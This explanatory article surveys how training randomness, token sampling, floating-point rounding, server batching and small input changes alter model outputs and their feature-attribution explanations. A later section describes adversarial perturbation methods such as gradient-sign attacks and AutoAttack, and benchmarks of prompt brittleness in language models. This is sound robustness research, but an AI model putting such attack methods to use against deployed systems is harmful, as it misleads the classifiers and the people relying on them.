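# How random variation and small input changes affect model outputs and their explanations

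## What can vary in a model's output and in its explanation?

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program tunes until the function fits a set of examples. The function takes an input, such as a photograph, a row of bank records or a written question, and returns an output. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, computes a score for each category and returns the one with the highest score as the label. Many systems also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A score can change a lot without changing the label, as long as the same category stays highest, but when the top scores are nearly tied, a very small change can switch the label. Language models work in a similar way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the categories. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the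 software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An explanation is an account of why the model returned a particular output, and people act on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses the list to decide whether to trust the prediction. A refused loan applicant can use such a list to decide what to change before applying again. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such an applicant, Alice. The first explanation attributes her refusal to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. A second run, with the same trained model and application, puts her savings, checking account and credit history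 at the top. She is refused both times, but the two lists would lead her to change different things.

### Methods of explanation

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which give each part of the input, called a feature, a number for its contribution to the output. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a column in a table.

The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this rate for every pixel of an image and displayed the magnitudes as a second image, called a saliency map. But a gradient can mislead because it only describes how the score changes very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) equals t when t is positive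 and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x accounts for the whole rise.

Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, e.g. an all-black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the product f = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for the baseline used.

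LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. To explain how the model classified a text, LIME makes copies of the text with randomly chosen words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's answers from the presence or absence of a few words, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.

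Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, d the number of features, and s the number of features in S. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The last bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set, and the weights make φᵢ the average of that change over all orders in which the features could arrive. For x1 × x2 at (1, 1), with zero for an absent feature, whichever feature arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

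*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which has since grown into a family of tools for estimating Shapley values. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the tools fill in values from other records, called the background data. The exact Shapley value of a feature is a sum of 2^(d−1) terms, one for each set of the other features, where d is the number of features. A model with twenty features has 524,288 terms per feature, so general-purpose tools use a sample of the sets.

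A probe instead explains what information a model holds internally. Researchers run the model on many inputs, record the activations (the intermediate numbers) at some layer, and train a small classifier to read a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that the activations carry the information but does not establish whether the model uses it.

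Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these self-explanations, and they include the step-by-step reasoning that a model may write before it answers. They doubt that self-explanations report genuine introspection, because the model generates them the same way as any other text and has no separate record of how it reached the answer.

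### Where variation enters

Explanations that ought to match can differ because of randomness in training. Training typically starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, study language models that differ only in this randomness but whose explanations can differ greatly. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats differences in what such models predict separately from differences in the basis of their decisions, since two models may give the same answer but rely on different features.

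After training, the input can change. Sensors add noise, people type an extra space, and an attacker may search for the small change that does the most damage. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a single comma can alter a language model's output.

The same input can produce slightly different results in a model's arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary. The difference is in the last digits and usually has no effect, but it can decide which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Language model software also commonly picks the next token at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance, so the output can differ even when every score is the same.

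The last source of variation is the explanation method itself. LIME deletes words at random, SHAP tools draw a sample of background records, and a self-explanation is generated by the same random token sampling as the answer. Gradients and integrated gradients have no random step, so they give the same result each time, apart from rounding. Probes fall in between because they must be trained, and training involves random choices. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports results for syntax probes, each trained with three random seeds (a seed is the starting number that fixes a computer's sequence of random choices). The accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for Gemma-4 E4B Base, and between 0.979 and 1.000 for Qwen3-14B Instruct.

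In practice, several of these sources act together, and separating them takes a deliberate experiment. Hwang and colleagues first varied the training seed while keeping the explainer fixed, then varied the explainer's sampling while keeping the trained model fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while the explainer's sampling changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. An organisation that wants steadier explanations therefore needs to know which source dominates before it spends money on reducing either.

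### Faithfulness and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers cannot observe the reasoning process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary with the task and the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three numerical measures of faithfulness do not always rank explanations in the same order.

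*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. The study covered 18 language models and used other language models as the observers. The models' explanations of their own outputs removed 11 to 37% of the observers' errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even when those models were stronger, which is evidence that a model has some special knowledge of itself. Still, in 5 to 15% of cases, every observer that had read the explanation predicted wrongly.

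Stability concerns the comparison of one explanation with another, and it has at least three meanings, which differ in what changes between the two.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Local stability | The input, slightly | The trained model and the explanation method |
| Re-run variance | The random choices of the explanation method | The trained model and the input |
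| Seed stability | The random seed of training, for the model or for a trained tool such as a probe | The training data and the input |

High local stability, high seed stability and low re-run variance all mean that the explanation changes little. The literature often uses the word "stability" for all three. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), it refers to how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, while *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) computes it from repeated runs of one explainer on one input.

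None of these properties guarantees another, and none guarantees faithfulness. A program that prints the same list of weights for every input and every model is stable in all three senses, but the list has nothing to do with the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has to add a condition that excludes such constant explanations to prove any useful result. It then proves that where a model's output jumps between neighbouring inputs, an explanation that follows the model cannot be locally stable.

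An explanation can have local stability without seed stability. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, and that one training run produces the model f = x1 and another produces f = x2. The two models give the same outputs on any data where x1 and x2 are equal, but the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere for the first and (0, 1) everywhere for the second. Each gradient describes its model exactly and is the same at every input and on every computation, yet retraining can replace one with the other. Seed stability is also possible without local stability. If every training run arrives at the same function, the gradient at any given input is the same across runs, however sharply it changes from one input to the next.

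Low variance between re-runs is the simplest property to check, so it is easy to mistake for the others. SHAP involves no randomness for logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, so any difference between the explanations of two fitted models must come from the models, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) observes. Repeatable explanations can also be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that condenses the background data into cluster centres. Compared with explanations from plain random sampling, its explanations varied much less between runs, but on one credit dataset they were roughly three to eight times as far from a reference that used the full background. Part of that gap may not be error, because condensing the background changes what it means for a feature to be "absent". Conversely, explanations that vary between runs can all be true. If a model's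 diagnosis depended on both age and chest pain, its self-explanation might mention age in one run and chest pain in the next, and both would be true but incomplete.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view of stability. It argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist. Robustness is a sensible filter, since an explanation that changes when nothing relevant in the model has changed deserves suspicion, but the constant list of weights would also pass it.

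### The larger of two numbers

Much of the difficulty is already present in a model with two features that returns the larger one, f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2). One can think of a risk score equal to the higher of two laboratory readings. A small neural network computes this function exactly. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, recalls the identities max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t) and t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Together they give a network with three ReLU units in a single layer between input and output:

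f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Two patients have the readings A = (1.00, 0.99) and B = (0.99, 1.00). The network computes 0.01 + 0.99 − 0 = 1.00 for A and 0 + 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 for B. Each reading differs by only 0.01 between the patients, and the output is the same. Neither the model nor its output involves randomness. The remaining question is which feature mattered.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of explanations assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that explains A and B differently is unfaithful. For this network, that conclusion is hard to accept without argument, because the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) contributes to the output at A but not at B.

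## Why does the same model give different outputs for the same input?

The network that computes the larger of two readings returns the same number every time it runs on the same readings. A language model often returns different text for the same question, even without retraining. This happens because the software usually draws each token at random and because rounding can shift the token scores slightly between runs.

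### Drawing a token at random

A language model's vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns their scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently between runs, write it as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token.

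Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. At T = 0.2 the formula first divides the scores by 0.2, giving 10, 7.5 and 0. The exponentials are now about 22,026, 1,808 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.92, 0.08 and 0.00. The last column of the table gives the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

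| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 38% |

To pick a token, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.57 selects the first token, a number between 0.57 and 0.92 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. The seed determines the sequence of these numbers, so anyone who reuses the seed and gets exactly the same scores can reproduce a randomly sampled answer token for token.

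Many systems also shorten the list before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.92, so the third is dropped and the other two rise to 0.62 and 0.38. This prevents very unlikely tokens from appearing, but chance still decides between leading tokens with similar probabilities.

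Each token the model chooses affects the scores for the next one, so one different token can change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. In one run the agent generates a command to look up the order, and in another it generates a command to escalate the case. The first few tokens of the command determine which one it generates, and after that the agent has different information in each run.

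How often the final answer changes depends heavily on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several models each question on a four-choice general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with 8 billion parameters, was consistent on 79% of the questions at temperature 0.3 but only 50% at temperature 1. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% and 94%, respectively.

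This variation is hardly visible in the benchmark score. At temperature 0.3, the small model's accuracy averaged 64.5% over the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Consistent answers could also be wrong, as they were for the same model on 22% of the questions.

### Rounding at temperature zero

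The softmax formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Identical scores then always produce identical text. But people who use hosted models still get different texts at temperature zero because the scores differ slightly between runs.

The differences come from rounding. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds every result in that range to one of them. The order in which it adds numbers can therefore change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016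 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

A language model's scores depend on many sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) can split among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows why the split depends on how many requests the GPU is handling. Suppose a request needs the sum a + b + c + d. If the request is alone, the GPU has cores to spare, so one core adds a + b, another adds c + d, and a final step combines the two halves. With four requests, there is enough work to give each core complete sums, so one core adds a, b, c and d in turn. Rounding can make the two totals differ.

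Servers group requests into batches to use the GPU much more efficiently, and they regroup them continually as requests arrive and finish. The order in which the GPU adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes how the results are rounded, which can change the model's output and also slightly shifts the activations that a probe reads.

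Changing the batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication on a GPU. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the first row of a matrix alone, it got different numbers from those it got for the same row in a batch of 2,048. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the more common explanation for varying outputs, concurrency, is incomplete. In that explanation, for which it quotes a passage by Yuan and colleagues as an example, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits each time, even though the cores work in parallel. Some operations do add results in order of arrival, but a language model normally needs none of them to compute its scores.

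This means a server can be deterministic but seem random to its users. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. But each user controls only one of those requests, and the others differ every time.

Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. There were 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the completions.

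The company's fix is batch invariance, which means that a request gets bit-for-bit the same numbers whatever other requests the server processes with it. This required new versions of normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, standard software might split a list of 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on how many cores need work. The new version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, so the order of addition stays the same. With all three changes, the 1,000 completions were identical.

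Batch size does not explain every case, however. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with greedy decoding and one request at a time, and repeated runs still produced different texts. At step 280, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest possible in BF16 for numbers of that size. The variation disappeared when they switched off the attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. They did not identify the mechanism inside the routine, so concurrency may still explain this case. In contrast, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that repeated single requests on an NVIDIA A10G gave identical outputs as long as the number format stayed the same.

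New software can also bring the problem back. AI agents now write GPU routines, and developers usually accept a routine if it is fast and its results are close enough to a reference. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published routines of this kind that process batches and found that 19 were not batch-invariant.

### Effects on probabilities and accuracy

Comparing texts misses changes too small to alter a token, so Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities themselves in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each test prompt 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen prompts, using four models, four types of GPU and batch sizes from 2 to 16. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so the model was always continuing the same text.

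For about 90% of the tracked probabilities, the gap between the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs was below 0.01%. Only about 1% of the gaps reached 5%. Most gaps were small partly because most of the tracked tokens had almost no chance of being selected. The gaps were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Softmax explains this pattern. Rounding moved the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but at temperature 1 a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If the score rises by 0.125, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53, but a probability of 0.990 becomes only 0.991. Rounding therefore changes probabilities most where the model has several good candidates.

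When the temperature is above zero, rounding also moves the boundaries that the random number falls between, so a fixed seed alone cannot guarantee the same text. In the three-token example, the first boundary is at 0.574. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.01, the boundary moves to about 0.572, and a random number of 0.573 selects the second token instead of the first.

Fu and colleagues found similar variation on all four types of GPU, and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that some models are less repeatable than others because their most likely next tokens more often have nearly equal probabilities, or because their answers are longer. Both give rounding more chances to change a token.

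Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have both problems. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for one model of each kind on two mathematics tests.

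| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

FP16 also uses 16 bits but stores numbers more finely than BF16. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the figure of 9.15 corresponds to fewer than three of them. On the larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, although over 90% of its answers in BF16 differed somewhere in their text. Most of those differences evidently did not change whether the final answer was correct. A one-point difference between two models on such a test may still be due only to rounding.

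Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones. They made different comparisons, which may explain the conflict. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the other prompts in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues spread each model over several GPUs and varied how many they used.

More precise arithmetic helps because it makes rounding errors much smaller than the usual gaps between scores. With FP32, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed between set-ups. But FP32 doubles the model's memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed. Neither method keeps the order of addition constant,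 so rounding errors can still change which score is highest when the top scores are close enough.

### The cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant software is slower because it cannot switch to the fastest way of splitting up each calculation. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest deterministic version.

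SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, adopted the method soon afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for two of SGLang's attention routines, with individual results from 24.4% to 46.0%. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

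*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) tested SGLang's deterministic mode. When all the requests were available from the start, it processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. The slowdown was larger when only some users needed determinism. With 11 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 if just one request required a deterministic answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower routines. At a load of 18 requests per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode, compared with 2.84 seconds in normal mode.

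The LLM-42 system relies on the fact that rounding rarely changes a token. In a test, 512-token answers from a busy server typically matched answers to the same requests run one at a time for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. LLM-42 therefore generates tokens with the normal fast software and then checks them in groups of a fixed size, so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If a token fails the check, the system replaces it with the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that ask for determinism are checked. When one request in 11 asked for it, the server produced 911 tokens per second, only slightly fewer than in normal mode.

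*MarginGate* (2026) takes this idea further and starts the check only when the gap between the leading scores is small.

Other systems keep the fast routines and hold the batch size constant instead. Most GPU routines give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to one fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates its answers. One step with 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with this method, compared with 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 19.4 with normal software.

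Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and the space that each request occupies, but still let prompts share a batch. Their faster version took only 0.5 to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The guarantee is narrower, since it holds only for runs with the same batch size and layout. But the result suggests that the slowdown of a third in SGLang comes from one particular method, and that determinism need not slow a model down so much.

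None of these systems is guaranteed to produce the same text after the hardware or software version changes, and users of hosted models usually can't control either.

### Deliberate randomness in other models

Some models that do not generate text also give random outputs by design. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step so that the network depends less on any single unit. Hydari and Iqbal note that software normally turns dropout off when the trained model is in use. Some practitioners leave it on and run the model many times on the same input, because the spread of the outputs gives a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

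Suppose a prediction is the sum of two units, which contribute 0.6 and 0.4. With dropout off, the output is always 1.0. With dropout on, each unit has a 50% chance of switching off, and the software doubles the contribution of any unit that remains to keep the average output at 1.0. The output is then 0, 0.8, 1.2 or 2.0 with equal probability.

A Bayesian neural network does something similar by storing a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it typically draws one set of parameters at random, computes the output, and repeats this with more sets. In both cases, a single output is only one sample, and the intended result is the average and spread of many samples.

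### Is determinism desirable?

Thinking Machines Lab treats unexplained variation as a defect to fix. Repeatable outputs make it easier to find bugs and reproduce scientific results. They also matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers receive. The program that generates the answers and the program that updates the model often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one of the company's experiments, training collapsed partway through when the method ignored this mismatch, but ran smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so exact agreement was not necessary.

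Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, a company that gives different answers to customers who ask the same question may face claims of deception or discrimination.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, so reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what the model can do and what it might do wrong. The paper reports that evaluations with a single greedy answer miss abilities that appear when the model has several attempts. It also reports that methods that sample many lines of reasoning and compare them became less accurate when made deterministic.

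The most persuasive argument for testing a model with repeated samples is safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a test with greedy decoding will probably never show it, but 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once.

These arguments are reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer. They are much weaker as objections to batch-invariant software, which does not require greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode lets users set a seed for each request at temperatures above zero, so a tester can draw 100 different answers with 100 seeds and later reproduce any dangerous one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental numerical variation. They accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits, but object to making it the default goal. They would rather aim for a stable distribution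 of answers, and for answers whose meaning stays the same even when the wording changes.

The main remaining obstacle to exactly repeatable outputs is computing overhead. Gond and colleagues expect only a small share of requests, such as evaluations and safety audits, to need exact repetition, and they argue that other users should not bear the overhead. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models sample several answers per question and report the average with error bars, or use FP32 if they have enough compute for only one greedy run.

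## How far can a small change to the input move the output?

Batch-invariant software makes a language model's scores repeatable for one exact input, but it doesn't prevent a typo or a little camera noise in the input from changing a model's output. The network that returns the larger of two readings moves its output by at most 0.01 when each reading moves by at most 0.01. With thousands of features, changes of that size can add up to a much larger change in the output, but only if they all push it in the same direction.

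A random perturbation is a small input change chosen without regard to the model, such as noise. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is a small change found by searching for the largest effect on the output.

### Ten thousand small changes

Take a linear score, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 10,000 features and weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. Each feature may move up or down by ε = 0.01. If feature i changes by δᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ.

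In the worst case, every feature with a positive weight goes up and every feature with a negative weight goes down. Each of the 10,000 terms is then +0.0001, and the score rises by 1.0. For any weights, the largest possible change is

ε × Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is 100 in this example.

If a coin toss decides the direction for each feature instead, each term is +0.0001 or −0.0001 with equal probability, and most of them cancel. The average change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the change is

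ε × √(Σ wᵢ²) = ε‖w‖₂

Here ‖w‖₂ = √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, so the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case.

The ratio of the two norms is at most √n, which it reaches when all weights have the same size. If a single weight dominates, the norms are almost equal, and the worst-case perturbation moves the output little further than a random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the ratio can reach 388. Testing with random noise will not reveal how far the worst-case perturbation can move the output. In the example, even a change of 0.05 is five standard deviations from zero, which happens in fewer than one in a million draws. If the label switches when the score rises by 0.5, the worst-case perturbation always switches it, but random noise practically never does.

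*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued on this basis that neural networks are so easy to mislead because they behave approximately like linear functions near an input and their inputs have many dimensions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. The accumulation of small changes may still matter, because they can add up along a path even if the function bends many times.

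### Adversarial images

Szegedy and colleagues (2014) reported that alterations invisible to people could change an image classifier's label. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced a fast way to find such alterations. Their method computes the gradient of the model's error for every pixel and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. This is the worst-case rule above with gradients in place of weights. An attacker can use the same kind of search to change the explanation instead of the label. Madry and colleagues (2018) repeated the step many times and trained models on the resulting images, a method called adversarial training. Researchers now compare such models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

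*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of random and worst-case perturbations on the same models. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The noise shifted each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise column covers only images the model originally classified correctly.

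| Training | Correct without changes | Still correct under random noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| On adversarial images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training helped against both noise and the attack, while training on noise gave no protection against the attack. For a linear score, this asymmetry follows from how the two norms are related. ‖w‖₂ is never larger than ‖w‖₁, so keeping ‖w‖₁ small limits both effects, but a small ‖w‖₂ still allows a ‖w‖₁ up to √n times as large.

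The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by 11 percentage points in the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated this reduction for 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

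On ImageNet the robust accuracies are lower, even with half that limit. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four of the best robust classifiers, and the strongest fell from 79.7% to 62.3% under attack. They then generated 1,008 images on which two robust models confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images designed to set it against another model, each model matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, which is chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The images were built to expose disagreement, so these match rates do not describe ordinary photographs. They do show that a model can resist small changes to its input and still draw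 the boundaries between categories in different places from people.

Large commercial models are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

Larger models and more training data help more against changes that aren't optimised with the model's gradients. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models with noise, overlaid geometric patterns, changes of artistic style and similar alterations. Among images that a model classified correctly before the change, the share it misclassified afterwards fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and by about 3 points for each tenfold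 increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two trends are not independent.

### Changes to a text that keep its meaning

Text has no equivalent of changing a number by 0.01. A typo or an extra space can change how a sentence is split into tokens. Because the model represents each token by its own list of numbers, an edit that a reader would hardly notice may change the numerical input a lot. Studies of text therefore usually define a small change as one that preserves the meaning, so that the correct answer stays the same.

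Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. These changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some tests, according to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026). Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the answer options could lower accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

Much of this early evidence came from small open models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extended it to two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and to open models of several sizes. They altered questions from existing tests in four ways. In 99.8% of the samples they checked, the altered question kept all the crucial information. For three of the four kinds of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful variant, in percentage points,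 averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters before or after the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
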